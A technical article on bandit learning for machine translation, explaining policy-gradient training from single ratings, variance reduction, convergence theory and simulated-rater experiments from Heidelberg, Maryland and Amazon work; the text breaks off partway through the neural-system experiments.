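# Bandit learning for machine translation from human ratings

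## Why translation researchers wanted to learn from ratings

Machine translation systems, which automatically translate text from one human language into another, ordinarily learn from large collections of sentences paired with translations that people wrote. In bandit learning, the system instead learns from a single score, such as a number of stars or a yes or no, for a translation it produced itself. These scores are much cheaper to collect than written translations. Researchers at Heidelberg University, the University of Maryland, Amazon and eBay developed the approach between about 2015 and 2020, at first with simulated scores and later with scores from real people.

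### Training on reference translations

A reference translation is a human-written translation used to train or test a translation system. The large collections come from parliamentary proceedings, multilingual news and web crawls. Given a source sentence x, a system assigns a probability p(y|x) to each possible translation y. Maximum likelihood training adjusts the system's parameters to make the references as probable as possible, by maximising the sum of log p(y|x) over all the pairs in the collection. An equally good translation that is worded differently from the reference earns no credit.

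The experiments used two kinds of translation system, statistical and neural. A log-linear statistical system describes each pair of source x and translation y by a list of numerical features φ(x,y), such as the probability of the translation under a model of the target language. It then computes p(y|x) = exp(w·φ(x,y)) / Σ exp(w·φ(x,y′)), where the sum runs over the candidate translations y′ and training sets the weights w. A neural system uses no hand-designed features. A network with up to millions of weights reads the source and produces the translation word by word, computing a probability for each next word from the source and the words so far, and p(y|x) is the product of these probabilities. The field moved from statistical to neural systems in the middle of the period, so the Heidelberg experiments of 2016 used statistical systems and those of 2017 added neural ones.

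Both families need training data of the right kind. Kreutzer (2020) points out in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Translation* that the domains with plenty of parallel text (parliamentary debates, news commentary, patents) may not match the style or topic that users care about. European Parliament debates, for example, are of limited use for training a system to translate product titles, and new reference translations of product titles cost money.

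### One translation, one score

Bandit feedback is a score for the one output that the system showed, with no correct answer and no score for any other output. The name comes from gambling. A "one-armed bandit" is a slot machine, and in the textbook problem a gambler faces a row of them, pulls one arm per round and sees only what that arm pays. What the other arms would have paid remains unknown. Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, carried the idea over to translation, where every possible translation of a sentence is in effect an arm. The protocol has four steps, which repeat for each new sentence:

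1. A source sentence x arrives.
2. The system produces one translation y, in most of the algorithms by drawing it at random according to p(y|x).
3. A person, or a program standing in for one, returns a score r.
4. The learning algorithm uses x, y and r to update the system's parameters.

The second step draws a translation at random because a system that always showed its most probable translation would never try an alternative. The system has to balance exploration (trying new translations) against exploitation (showing those to which it already assigns high probability). Training aims for a high expected reward, which is the average score over translations drawn from the system's own distribution. Each update follows a noisy estimate of the direction in which that average rises.

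A figure from *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber, 2017) shows how little information a single score provides. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a twenty-word sentence has 50,000²⁰, or approximately 10⁹⁴, possible outputs, and exactly one of them receives a score. This number exaggerates the real choice, because nearly all the other outputs are gibberish. But even if the system considered only sensible translations, the score wouldn't show which words were at fault. Three stars out of five for a twenty-word translation might mean one ruinous word or twenty slightly clumsy ones, and the system can't tell which. Researchers in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) call this the credit assignment problem.

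### What different kinds of feedback cost

People can respond to a translation in many ways, and the ways that demand less of them generally carry less information.

| Feedback | What the person does | Information for the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Writes a translation from scratch | A complete good answer |
| Correction (post-edit) | Repairs the system's output | A good answer close to that output |
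| Preference | Reads two outputs and picks the better | Their order, with no measure of how good either is |
| Graded rating | Gives one output, say, one to five stars | The rough quality of that output |
| Binary judgment | Accepts or rejects one output | Whether it passed some threshold |
| Click | Uses the website as usual | An indirect hint that the translation served its purpose |

Counting bits gives a rough idea of the drop in information. A five-star rating has five possible values, so it carries at most 2.3 bits, whereas picking out one word sequence among 10⁹⁴ takes about 312. Real sentences are far more predictable than random sequences, so a reference carries much less than 312 bits, but still far more than a rating.

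The order in the table is only rough, and preferences are hard to place in it. A choice between two outputs carries at most one bit, less than a star rating, and it is not strictly bandit feedback because the person has seen two outputs. In its favor, Sokolov and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, in some problems, querying the loss at two points brings convergence close to that of learning from full information. They add that such feedback requires twice as much from users, who may not give it at all if they are short of time. Clicks are also hard to place because feedback that takes little effort can still be reliable, and on eBay a system eventually learned more from clicks than from star ratings.

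The main argument for ratings was that they are easier to collect than translations. A bilingual person can read a source sentence and judge a translation of it much faster than they can write one, as Nguyen and colleagues argue, and people who are not fully bilingual can often give a usable judgment too. This is surely right, though Nguyen and colleagues didn't time anyone. The closest measurement is for marking errors, a slightly richer kind of feedback than rating. In *Correct Me If You Can*, Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) had ten people correct some machine translations of TED talks and only mark the wrong words in others. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it.

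Ratings looked even cheaper to collect for websites with many users. Facebook already displayed a row of stars under its machine translations, and eBay had a similar form. Kreutzer notes that outsiders could not tell whether either company used the ratings to improve its system; such ratings often went into evaluation or market analysis. *A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2017), written by the organisers of a competition run by Amazon and Heidelberg, suggests inferring feedback from users' behaviour instead of asking for it. Copying a translation and pasting it elsewhere would count in its favour, and correcting it would count against it.

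In other situations, nobody could supply anything better than a rating. A person who needs a machine translation often cannot read one of the two languages, and so cannot write a reference translation. Someone listening to live translated speech only has time to signal whether it made sense. Sokolov and colleagues wanted a method for cases like these, where references were unavailable, and did not expect partial feedback to beat full references.

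### BLEU as a measure and as a simulated rater

Experiments used BLEU, an automatic score for overlap with a reference translation, to measure improvement, and early ones also used it in place of human ratings. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM introduced the score in *BLEU* in 2002 because human evaluations could take months. It counts how many of the output's single words, and sequences of two, three and four words, also occur in the reference.

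If the reference is "the cat is on the mat" and the output is "the cat sat on the mat", five of the output's six words match. So do three of its five word pairs ("the cat", "on the", "the mat") and one of its four triples ("on the mat"), but none of its three four-word sequences. BLEU is the geometric mean of these four fractions, multiplied by a brevity penalty. The penalty is 1 unless the output is shorter than the reference, in which case it is exp(1 − reference length / output length). To keep repetition from inflating the score, BLEU counts a word at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, so the output "the the the the the the the" gets two matches out of seven.

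BLEU pools the counts from all the sentences in a test set before it takes the mean. The result is usually given on a scale of 0 to 100, but 100 is not a realistic target. In the IBM paper, a human translator scored about 35 against four references and about 26 against two.

The formula works poorly for single sentences. In the cat example, one of the four fractions is zero, so the geometric mean is zero, and an output with one wrong word gets the same score as nonsense. Sentence-BLEU therefore needs smoothing, a small adjustment that removes the zeros. Chen and Cherry (2014) compared seven smoothing methods in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*. The choice of method greatly changes the cat sentence's score. Replacing the zero match count with 0.1 gives 25, while replacing it with 0.01, the value used in the Amazon competition, gives 14. The method of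 Nguyen and colleagues, which adds one to the counts for sequences of two or more words, gives 49.

A simulated rater is a program that computes such a score against a hidden reference and passes only the number to the learner. Papineni and colleagues warned from the start that BLEU needs to agree with human judgment only on average over a test set, and that scores for individual sentences will often diverge from it. Chen and Cherry measured sentence-level agreement on translations into English, and their best smoothing method reached a rank correlation of 0.236 with human judges. This means that when people preferred one of two translations, sentence-BLEU scored that one higher about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An experiment with a simulated rater can therefore show that an algorithm can raise a score it receives one sentence at a time, but it is much weaker evidence that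 readers would like the result.

### Where the idea came from

The mathematics of bandits dates back to work by Herbert Robbins in 1952 and found commercial success in online advertising. A website shows a visitor one advertisement and records whether the visitor clicks, but gets no data on the advertisements it didn't show. This is a contextual bandit because the choice of advertisement depends on a context (the visitor and the page). Translation fits the same description, with the source sentence as the context. But standard bandit algorithms assume there are few enough options to try each one, and a sentence has too many possible translations for that.

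The objective came from minimum risk training, a method from translation research that adjusts a system to lower its expected loss, for example 1 − BLEU averaged over the system's possible outputs. Lowering expected loss is the same as raising expected reward. Chiang (2012) describes minimum risk training as one of the two ways of training log-linear translation models, along with maximum likelihood, and other researchers later extended it to neural systems. It depends on references because it scores many candidate translations of the same sentence. The Heidelberg researchers kept the objective but stopped scoring many candidates per sentence, a change they called "banditizing" the objective.

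Researchers had tried yes-or-no feedback before. *Machine Translation with Binary Feedback* (Saluja, Lane and Zhang, 2012), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University, added "good" and "bad" labels to the training of a statistical system for Chinese travel phrases. The system's BLEU score on 246 test sentences rose from 37.97 to 43.15, while a standard tuning method reached 38.94. That is a large gain, but the labels came from a program, not from people. The program labeled a translation good if its sentence-BLEU was above 80 and bad if it was below 20. An output that scores above 80 is close to a copy of the reference, so a "good" label carried much more information than a user's thumbs-up would have. The training also used several hundred ordinary reference translations throughout.

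### The groups and the years

Most of the work came from Stefan Riezler's group in Heidelberg. Its first bandit paper, written with Tanguy Urvoy of Orange Labs, is dated 2015 in later citations, and two more papers on statistical systems followed in 2016. The busiest year was 2017. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler, 2017) extended the method to neural systems, the Maryland group published its own neural algorithm, and Amazon and Heidelberg held their competition. That year, Carolin Lawrence and co-authors also studied learning from stored logs, which suits companies better than updating a live system after every click.

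This research began using human feedback in 2018. Kreutzer and Riezler worked with two eBay researchers on ratings and clicks from the company's site, while *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) used recruited raters. In a 2019 paper, the system chose which kind of feedback to request, taking its cost into account. The study of corrections and markings came out in 2020, as did Kreutzer's thesis, which brought most of this work together.

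### Why every system starts pre-trained

Each of these translation systems was first trained on reference translations in the ordinary way and learned from scores only afterwards, usually for domain adaptation, which means making a system trained on one kind of text better at translating another. Kreutzer and colleagues, for instance, trained their neural system on European Parliament debates and then adapted it to news commentary and TED talks.

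A translation system needs pre-training before it can learn from ratings of randomly drawn outputs, because an untrained system spreads its probability more or less evenly over the vocabulary. Drawing from 50,000 words at random, it would produce any particular four-word sequence about once in 6 × 10¹⁸ attempts. Practically every output would be equally worthless and earn the same low score, so the system would have nothing to learn from. Pre-training concentrates the probability on passable sentences, whose scores differ in ways that an algorithm can use. The Heidelberg group could train systems from scratch for tasks with far fewer possible outputs, such as recognising printed characters.

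Pre-training also limits what the ratings can do. If the pre-trained system gives a good translation almost no probability, that translation will almost never come up for a rating, so the ratings mainly shift probability among translations the system was already reasonably likely to produce. The need for pre-training is also hard to reconcile with one of the larger hopes for the method. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that avoiding expensive data might extend machine translation to languages that developers had ignored, but their own systems started from 186,000 sentence pairs for German and English and 190,000 for Chinese and English, more than many of those languages have.

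## How a system learns online from one score per translation

In the last step of the bandit protocol, the system uses a single score to update thousands or millions of parameters. The translation researchers did this with the policy gradient, a reinforcement learning technique. Ronald Williams published its simplest form, REINFORCE, in 1992. In reinforcement learning terms, the translation system is a policy, meaning a probability distribution over the possible translations of a source sentence.

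### The expected reward and its gradient

For one source sentence x, the expected reward is

J = Σ p(y|x) r(y)

The sum runs over all possible translations y, and the full objective also averages J over source sentences. Changing the system's parameters θ changes the probabilities but not the reward of any given translation. The gradient, which lists the slope of J with respect to each parameter, is therefore

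∇J = Σ r(y) ∇p(y|x)

Computing it in this form would take a score for every possible translation. But ∇log p equals ∇p / p, so p ∇log p can stand in for ∇p:

∇J = Σ p(y|x) · r(y) ∇log p(y|x)

This is now an average of r(y) ∇log p(y|x), weighted by the system's own probabilities, and a random draw from those probabilities gives an estimate of it. The system draws one translation ỹ, receives r(ỹ) and makes the update

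θ ← θ + γ r(ỹ) ∇log p(ỹ|x)

where the learning rate γ sets the size of the step. The estimate is unbiased, which means that it equals the true gradient on average. A translation that the system doesn't draw contributes nothing to this particular update, but its chance of being drawn is exactly its weight in the sum, so over many rounds it contributes its due share. (For a translation with a probability of one in a trillion, "many rounds" is longer than any experiment.)

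The formula contains no derivative of r, so the learning algorithm doesn't need information about how the reward was produced. The reward can come from a person, a click or a program.

In a log-linear system, ∇log p(ỹ|x) equals φ(x,ỹ) − E[φ(x,y)], the features of the drawn translation minus the average features of all translations under the current weights. Sokolov and colleagues built their first algorithm on this difference. If a translation scores well and has more of some feature than the average translation, that feature's weight goes up. When there were too many translations to sample from directly, they added random noise to the model's scores and took the highest-scoring translation as an approximate sample.

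After the last round of the Heidelberg algorithms, the researchers kept the version of the weights that had done best on a development set with reference translations. They also tuned the learning rate on development data. A company with no references would have to find another way to decide when to stop.

### A worked example

Suppose a sentence has only three candidate translations, A, B and C. The system gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a rater would give them rewards of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4. A, the most probable translation, would therefore get the lowest reward. The system's parameters are three logits, raw scores that it exponentiates and normalises to get the probabilities.

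The expected reward is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.37. The exact gradient for each logit is the candidate's probability times (its reward minus this average), which gives −0.102 for A, 0.099 for B and 0.003 for C. Probability should move from A to B, and C's probability should stay about the same because its reward is close to average.

The learner can't compute this, because it receives only one reward. When it draws a candidate, the component of ∇log p for that candidate's logit is 1 minus the candidate's probability. For each other candidate's logit, the component is the negative of that candidate's probability. Multiplying these components by the reward gives the updates below, for a learning rate of 1.

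| Candidate drawn | Chance | Change to A, B, C with the raw reward | Change to A, B, C after subtracting 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | +0.080, −0.060, −0.020 | −0.068, +0.051, +0.017 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.420, +0.490, −0.070 | −0.198, +0.231, −0.033 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.240, −0.120, +0.360 | −0.018, −0.009, +0.027 |
| Weighted average | | −0.102, +0.099, +0.003 | −0.102, +0.099, +0.003 |

With the raw reward, the most likely update moves A's logit in the wrong direction. Six times out of ten, the system draws A and raises A's logit by 0.08, because every reward is positive and a positive reward always makes the drawn translation more probable. The average update is in the right direction only because the rarer draws of B and C lower A's logit by much more.

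Subtracting the average reward of 0.37 from the score first shows whether a translation is better or worse than average. A is worse, so drawing A now lowers its logit by 0.068. The weighted average of the updates stays the same, but their variance, summed over the three logits, falls from 0.133 to 0.0125. With high variance, the learner must take small steps and wait for the errors to cancel out.

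### Control variates

The number 0.37 in the example is a baseline, the most common kind of control variate. It introduces no bias. The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their gradients add up to zero. The average of ∇log p over the system's own draws is therefore also zero, and subtracting any constant multiple of ∇log p does not change the expected update.

Kreutzer and colleagues set this out in general terms. Let X be the noisy estimate and Y some other random quantity that tends to rise and fall with X and has a known average E[Y]. Then X − cY + cE[Y] has the same average as X, and its variance is

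Var(X) + c² Var(Y) − 2c Cov(X,Y)

The variance is smallest when c = Cov(X,Y) / Var(Y). The first Y tested was ∇log p times a running average of the rewards so far, which is the baseline from the example. It gave a further gain of about one BLEU point. The second was ∇log p alone, with c estimated from the data for every parameter, and it made little difference.

An error in the paper may be part of the reason. Its formula for the best c divides by Var(X) instead of Var(Y), and its formula for the running estimate repeats the error. In the three-candidate example, the correct formula gives a c of 0.49 (if all three logits share one value) and reduces the variance to 0.005, which is lower than with the average reward. The printed formula gives 1.98 and makes the variance about nine times as large as with no control variate. It is unclear whether the experiments used the printed formula.

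Whether the system maximises a reward or minimises a loss also affects the noise. The first Heidelberg algorithm minimised a loss of 1 − r, so a perfect translation caused no update and any translation with a lower score became less probable. This is the same as using a baseline of 1. In the example, it gives a variance of 0.148, slightly higher than with no baseline.

A single running average is a weak baseline because sentences differ in difficulty. If every reasonable translation of an easy sentence scores around 0.8, a baseline of 0.37 makes the system reinforce whichever one it draws. Drawing several translations of the same sentence would reduce the noise, and translation training has since adopted this approach. *PEGRL* (2026), a method that trains a system to translate and then to correct its own output, uses the same log-derivative gradient but averages over several sampled translations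 of each source. Each extra sample requires only computing time when a program does the rating, but another human judgment when people do.

### Three objectives for log-linear systems

A system can also use this kind of feedback to maximise objectives other than the expected reward. In *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback*, Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues (2016) compared three objectives. Each is a bandit version of an established way of training on references. They differ in what the system samples and how it scales the step.

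For the expected reward, the update to the feature weights w is the one derived above:

w ← w + γ r(ỹ) [φ(x,ỹ) − E[φ(x,y)]]

In pairwise preference learning, the rater chooses between two translations instead of scoring one. The system draws the first, yᵢ, in the usual way and the second, yⱼ, from a copy of the model with all its weights negated, which favours translations that the current model scores low. If the rater judges the first to be at least as good, the weights don't change. If the rater prefers the second, the pair gets a reward of −1, and the update has the same form as before, with the difference in features, φ(x,yᵢ) − φ(x,yⱼ), in place of the features of a single translation. In a second variant, the penalty is the size of the gap between the rater's scores for the two translations, which a simulated rater can supply but a person who only picks the better one can't.

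The cross-entropy objective is Σ r(y) log p(y|x). If r were 1 for the reference and 0 for everything else, this would be ordinary maximum likelihood training. The sum weights each translation by its reward alone, yet the system draws translations according to p, so those it already favours turn up too often. Dividing by the probability corrects for this:

w ← w + γ [r(ỹ) / p(ỹ|x)] [φ(x,ỹ) − E[φ(x,y)]]

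(The same technique is also used in learning from logged data.) The cross-entropy objective is attractive because, written as a loss to minimise, it is convex in the weights of a log-linear system, so any local minimum is also a global one. The other two objectives can have many local minima that are not global.

The cross-entropy objective has two drawbacks. The first is that maximising it does not maximise the expected reward. In the three-candidate example, a system free to choose any probabilities would maximise the cross-entropy objective by making them proportional to the rewards, at about 0.15, 0.54 and 0.31. Its expected reward would then be 0.53, while a system that maximised the expected reward directly would put all the probability on B and approach 0.7. This matters less if the finished system always outputs its most probable translation, since that is B in both cases.

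The other drawback is the division by p. In the example, drawing C would raise its logit by 3.6, ten times as much as under the expected reward, even though C is barely better than average. To limit these jumps, Sokolov and colleagues replaced any probability below 0.005 with 0.005 in their translation experiment. For a translation below that threshold, which probably includes most translations of a long sentence, the update is just the expected-reward update multiplied by 200. Clipping also means the estimate is no longer strictly unbiased, which their convergence analysis does not address.

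### How fast the three objectives converge

The first Heidelberg paper had already shown that the expected-reward algorithm converges, using a theorem that Polyak and Tsypkin published in 1973. The theorem's conditions are mild. The update must on average point in a direction that improves the objective, its size must be bounded, and the learning rate must shrink, but not too quickly (1/t works, where t is the round number). Because the objective averages over all the sentences that might arrive, the convergence result also applies to sentences the system hasn't seen. Strictly, this requires a new sentence in every round, but in the 2016 translation experiment the system went through the same 40,444 sentences several times.

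The 2016 analysis added convergence rates. For the expected-reward and pairwise objectives, bringing the expected squared length of the gradient below ε takes O(1/ε²) updates, meaning that the number grows at most in proportion to 1/ε². The cross-entropy objective, with a small penalty on large weights to make it strongly convex, needs at best O(1/ε) updates. Making ε ten times smaller therefore multiplies the bound by 100 in the first case and by 10 in the second. The two rates aren't directly comparable, though, because ε in the cross-entropy case is the distance from the best value of that objective.

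The pairwise method with simple better-or-worse feedback learned fastest in the experiment on adapting a French-English system from parliamentary debates to news commentary. In theory, cross-entropy should have been faster.

| Objective | Updates until the best development score | Learning rate in that run | Variance of the update at a common learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 281,000 | 0.000001 | 35 |
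| Expected reward | 370,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00031 |
| Pairwise (binary) | 115,000 | 0.0001 | 0.000038 |

Sokolov and colleagues attribute the result to constants that O(1/ε²) leaves out. The number of updates grows in proportion to the variance of the gradient estimate and to a constant L, which measures how abruptly the gradient changes as the weights move. Both were smallest for the pairwise method. The variance for cross-entropy was about 100,000 times that for the expected reward. The factor of 200 from clipping could alone account for much of this difference, since it multiplies the variance by up to 40,000. Low variance allows larger steps, and the best learning rate for the pairwise method was a hundred times that for cross-entropy.

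This explanation is sensible, but the measurements support it only loosely. Cross-entropy had by far the highest variance and still finished ahead of the expected reward. In the paper's second task, finding noun phrases in English sentences, the pairwise variant that needed the fewest updates had three times the variance of the expected-reward method. Gradient variances are also hard to compare across objectives, because dividing an objective by 100 would divide the variance of its gradients by 10,000 without making the system any better.

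The pairwise method's lead is also smaller than the number of updates suggests, because 115,000 pairs contain 230,000 translations to read. This is still fewer translations than the other methods used.

All these bounds concern how soon the algorithm reaches a flat point of its objective, which can be a poor place to stop. Suppose the system in the example had started with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Its expected reward would be only 0.21, but the squared length of the gradient would be less than 1/200 of its original value, because the system would hardly ever draw B and learn how good it is. By the theorem's criterion, this system would be closer to convergence than the original one, even though it is much worse.

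The convergence bounds give no information about translation quality. They also don't account for rater mistakes, because the analysis treats the feedback as a fixed function of the translation. Random errors that average to zero would keep the gradient unbiased but increase its variance. A systematic error, such as a preference for short translations, would change the objective, and the algorithm would converge just as well while optimizing the wrong objective.

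### Moving to neural systems

The policy gradient carries over to neural systems without change, since it needs only a way to draw a translation and a way to compute ∇log p. Kreutzer and colleagues drew each word at random according to the network's probabilities and fed it back in before drawing the next. The log-probability of the sentence is the sum over its words, so the update is

θ ← θ + γ r(ỹ) Σ ∇log p(ỹₜ | ỹ₁…ỹₜ₋₁, x)

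where the sum runs over the positions t. This is the maximum likelihood update with the system's own sentence in place of the reference, scaled by the reward. It also removes a mismatch in ordinary training, where the network learns to continue the words of the reference and never meets its own mistakes.

Pairwise learning was harder to transfer to neural systems. In a log-linear system, negating the weights reverses the ranking of whole translations. A neural system assigns probabilities one word at a time, so negating its output scores reverses only the ranking of the next word, and a sentence made entirely of words drawn this way is gibberish unrelated to the source. Kreutzer and colleagues therefore chose one position at random in the second translation, drew that word from the reversed distribution and drew the others normally. For both translations, they conditioned each word's probabilities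 on the words the system considered most likely so far, not on the words it had drawn.

The second translation in a pair thus usually has one badly chosen word. A rater should spot it easily, but the system probably learns less from such pairs about the finer differences between two decent translations.

Kreutzer and colleagues also suggest why pairs might reduce variance. If two estimates tend to err in opposite directions, as antithetic variates do, their average is steadier than either, because its variance is ¼[Var(X₁) + Var(X₂) + 2Cov(X₁,X₂)] and the covariance is negative. Pairing a translation from the model's usual distribution with one from its reverse could work this way, but only under certain assumptions. Changing a single word also makes the two translations much less opposite than in the log-linear case.

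### A critic that predicts the score

The neural update multiplies every word's gradient by the same reward, so the good words in a bad translation get the same low reward as the bad ones. Actor-critic methods treat the translation system as the actor and add a second network, the critic, which learns to predict rewards.

Nguyen and colleagues first tried an actor-critic method that Bahdanau and co-authors had designed for translation. For each possible next word, its critic estimates Q, the expected reward if the system adds that word to the translation so far and then continues as usual. The update can therefore use every word in the vocabulary, including those the system didn't draw. Nguyen and colleagues couldn't get reasonable results with this method, and they give two reasons.

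Bahdanau's critic was given the reference translation during training, which makes predicting the score far easier, but the bandit setting has no reference. Bahdanau's method also used the reference to compute a reward after each word, whereas a rater scores only the finished sentence. Bahdanau and co-authors had reported that their method got worse when the reward came only at the end. The critic also had to estimate values for 50,000 words at each position, nearly all of which the system never tried, and it often overestimated the rare ones. Those errors directly affected the gradient and could make the system favour words that nobody had ever scored.

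Their solution was advantage actor-critic, a method that Mnih and co-authors had published in 2016. The critic now predicts just one number at each position, V, the final reward to expect given the source and the words so far. The update for the word at position t uses the difference between the actual reward and this prediction, which is called the advantage:

θ ← θ + γ Σ [r(ỹ) − V(ỹ₁…ỹₜ₋₁, x)] ∇log p(ỹₜ | ỹ₁…ỹₜ₋₁, x)

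V is a baseline that depends on the sentence and the position within it. It accounts for differences in difficulty between sentences, for which a single running average is too crude. It is also much safer than Q when the critic is wrong. V depends only on the words before position t, so its prediction cancels out on average over the possible words at t, and a bad critic makes the updates noisier but doesn't bias them.

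In an invented example, a five-word translation receives a reward of 0.5. The critic predicts 0.6 before each of the first three words, but the third word is a mistake, and the critic predicts 0.4 before each of the last two. The first three words then get an advantage of −0.1 and the last two +0.1. The system becomes less likely to produce the mistake and more likely to recover from it in the same way. It also becomes less likely to produce the first two words, which were not mistakes, and only further translations with the same beginning can correct this. With a running average of 0.37 as the baseline, the system would have reinforced all five words, including the mistake.

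The critic was a full encoder-decoder network with the same layer sizes as the translation system. After each reward, the algorithm updated the translation system and then the critic. The critic's update reduced the squared error Σ (V − r)² between each of its predictions, V, and the reward, r. Training took 41 seconds per batch of 64 sentences, compared with 18 for supervised training.

Before bandit learning began, Nguyen and colleagues also trained the critic for several passes on the pre-trained system's translations of its own training data, scoring them against the available references. With human raters, the critic would either have to start with automatic scores that might not match what people prefer, or need many ratings before it became useful.

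### How many ratings the theory requires

Unlike the earlier rates, later theory accounts for how the pre-trained system affects the number of rewards needed. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) analysed a variant of REINFORCE for models that produce a sequence word by word and receive one reward at the end, 1 if the whole sequence is correct and 0 otherwise. If the pre-trained model gives the correct sequence probability α, the algorithm needs a number of rewards roughly proportional to 1/α + 1/ε to raise that probability to 1 − ε. They prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case.

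If the pre-trained system produces the right output once in a thousand tries, 1/α is a thousand, which is manageable. For random guesses at a twenty-word sentence, 1/α is about 10⁹⁴, which shows why pre-training is needed. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also show that a reward after every word removes the exponential dependence on length. The older actor-critic method relied on such rewards, but people who rate whole translations don't provide them. A baseline doesn't improve the worst-case rate, although it can help a good deal in ordinary cases.

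The proofs study a problem that is harder than real translation in one way, because they assume a single correct output and no credit for a close one. In practice, a sentence has many acceptable translations, and a rater can give three stars to a half-good one. The problem is also easier in that only the network's last, linear layer learns, and the proofs assume that some setting of that layer ranks the correct next word first by a clear margin.

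Other theoretical work examines how much loss a system incurs while it is still learning, which matters when real users read every translation. In *Bandit and Delayed Feedback in Online Structured Prediction*, Shibukawa, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025) studied a learner that makes T predictions, each from a set of K possible outputs, and observes only the loss of each prediction. They bound the surrogate regret, which is the learner's total loss minus the best fixed linear model's total on a smoother stand-in for that loss. Earlier algorithms kept this regret below a constant, regardless of T, when the learner saw the correct output after every round. With bandit feedback, their first algorithm has a bound of O(√(KT)).

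That result is good when K is small but useless for translation. Each prediction loses at most 1, so the total loss over T rounds can't exceed T anyway, and √(KT) is greater than T whenever there are more possible outputs than rounds. The algorithm also explores by occasionally choosing uniformly at random from all possible outputs, so a translation system using it would sometimes show users strings of random words.

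A second algorithm has a bound of O(T^(2/3)), in which K doesn't appear explicitly. It works for losses that are linear in a numerical encoding of the correct output, so each observed loss gives some information about many outputs. Shibukawa and colleagues apply it to classification, assigning several labels to an item, and ranking. Ten items can be ranked in 3.6 million orders. Over a million rounds, the first bound is too large to be informative (leaving constants aside), while the second is a little under half the maximum loss.

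Feedback may also arrive D rounds late, for example when a user rates a translation after the system has moved on to other sentences. The bounds then become O(√((K+D)T)) and O(D^(1/3)T^(2/3)), so a delay of a thousand rounds makes the second bound ten times as large.

None of this extends usefully to translation. BLEU limits credit for repeated words, takes a geometric mean and applies a brevity penalty, so there is no obvious compact encoding in which it is linear. Treating every possible translation as a separate class would satisfy the conditions, but the bound would again depend on the number of classes. The analysis also assumes a linear model and exactly one output with zero loss. Shibukawa and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had previously addressed general structured prediction under bandit feedback. They don't cite the Heidelberg papers, which had addressed it ten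 years earlier and proved convergence but did not bound regret.

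## Experiments with simulated raters

Until 2018, researchers tested bandit learning for translation with programs as raters. These experiments showed that a system can improve considerably from one score per translation, even if the scores are coarse or noisy. They are weaker evidence about learning from human ratings, because the programs computed their scores from reference translations, which human ratings were supposed to replace.

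### The design

Researchers simulated ratings by taking an ordinary collection of source sentences with reference translations and hiding the references from the learner, so that only the simulated rater could use them. The Amazon competition, hosted by the WMT conference, used the same design, with a web service as the rater (WMT, 2017).

The hidden references also provided a scale for judging the results. The floor is the pre-trained system's BLEU score on text from the new domain. The ceiling is the score the same system reached when the Heidelberg researchers trained or tuned it on references from that domain in the ordinary way. If the floor is 27, the ceiling is 33 and bandit learning reaches 31, it has closed two thirds of the gap. This share is often more informative than the raw gain, because the gap varied from less than two points to almost twelve.

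Simulated raters can supply far more ratings than people can. In the first Heidelberg experiment, Sokolov and colleagues went through 43,194 sentences a hundred times, which took 4.3 million scores per run, and they averaged the results over five runs. At ten seconds per rating, one person would need about six years of full-time work to supply the scores for a single run. Simulation also let the researchers compare algorithms on identical data and, later, add a known amount of noise to the ratings.

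The drawback is that the simulated ratings and the final evaluation used nearly the same measure. The system learned from a sentence-level overlap score, and the researchers then tested it with BLEU. A system that learned to raise BLEU in a way that readers disliked would still count as a success. An overlap score also gives the system information about the wording of one particular reference, and the test references come from the same kind of source. A person would give five stars to any good translation, however it was worded. Human ratings could therefore produce a smaller gain in BLEU than simulated ones, even if they improved the translations more.

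### Statistical systems

The first experiment adapted a French-English system from European Parliament debates to news commentary. The system listed its 5,000 best translations of each sentence, and learning could only reorder them by adjusting the weights of 15 features. Learning from simulated ratings raised BLEU from 25.79 to 27.05. Tuning on reference translations of news raised it to 28.54, so the simulated ratings achieved 46% of that gain.

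Sokolov and colleagues compared this with dueling bandits, a method that shifts the weights slightly in a random direction and translates the sentence with both the old and the new weights. If the rater scores the new translation higher, the method takes a step in that direction. It reached 27.31, slightly more than the single-score method, but needed two scored translations per round.

*Learning Structured Predictors from Bandit Feedback for Interactive NLP* (Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2016) tested the three objectives for log-linear systems on the same pair of domains, using two setups. One again re-ranked a fixed list of translations using 15 features. The other searched for new translations after every update and used about 200,000 features, many of them for individual translation rules and word pairs.

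| | BLEU, re-ranking a fixed list | BLEU, translating anew |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 25.88 | 26.51 |
| Expected reward | 26.89 | 26.67 |
| Pairwise preferences | 27.45 | 27.33 |
| Cross-entropy | 27.63 | 27.13 |
| Tuned on news references | 28.41 | 28.31 |

All the gains were statistically significant, but the expected-reward method gained the least in both setups, and only 0.16 points with the large feature set. It was also slow, needing 3.8 million rounds in the re-ranking setup to reach its best development score, against 1.2 million for each of the others. On this evidence, pairwise preferences looked like the best choice for real users, since they worked well and users would only have to say which of two translations was better.

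### Neural systems on news and TED talks

The order was reversed with neural systems. Kreutzer and colleagues trained a French-English network on 1.6 million sentence pairs from the European Parliament. They then used simulated ratings to adapt it to news commentary (40,000 sentences) or TED talks (153,000 sentences).

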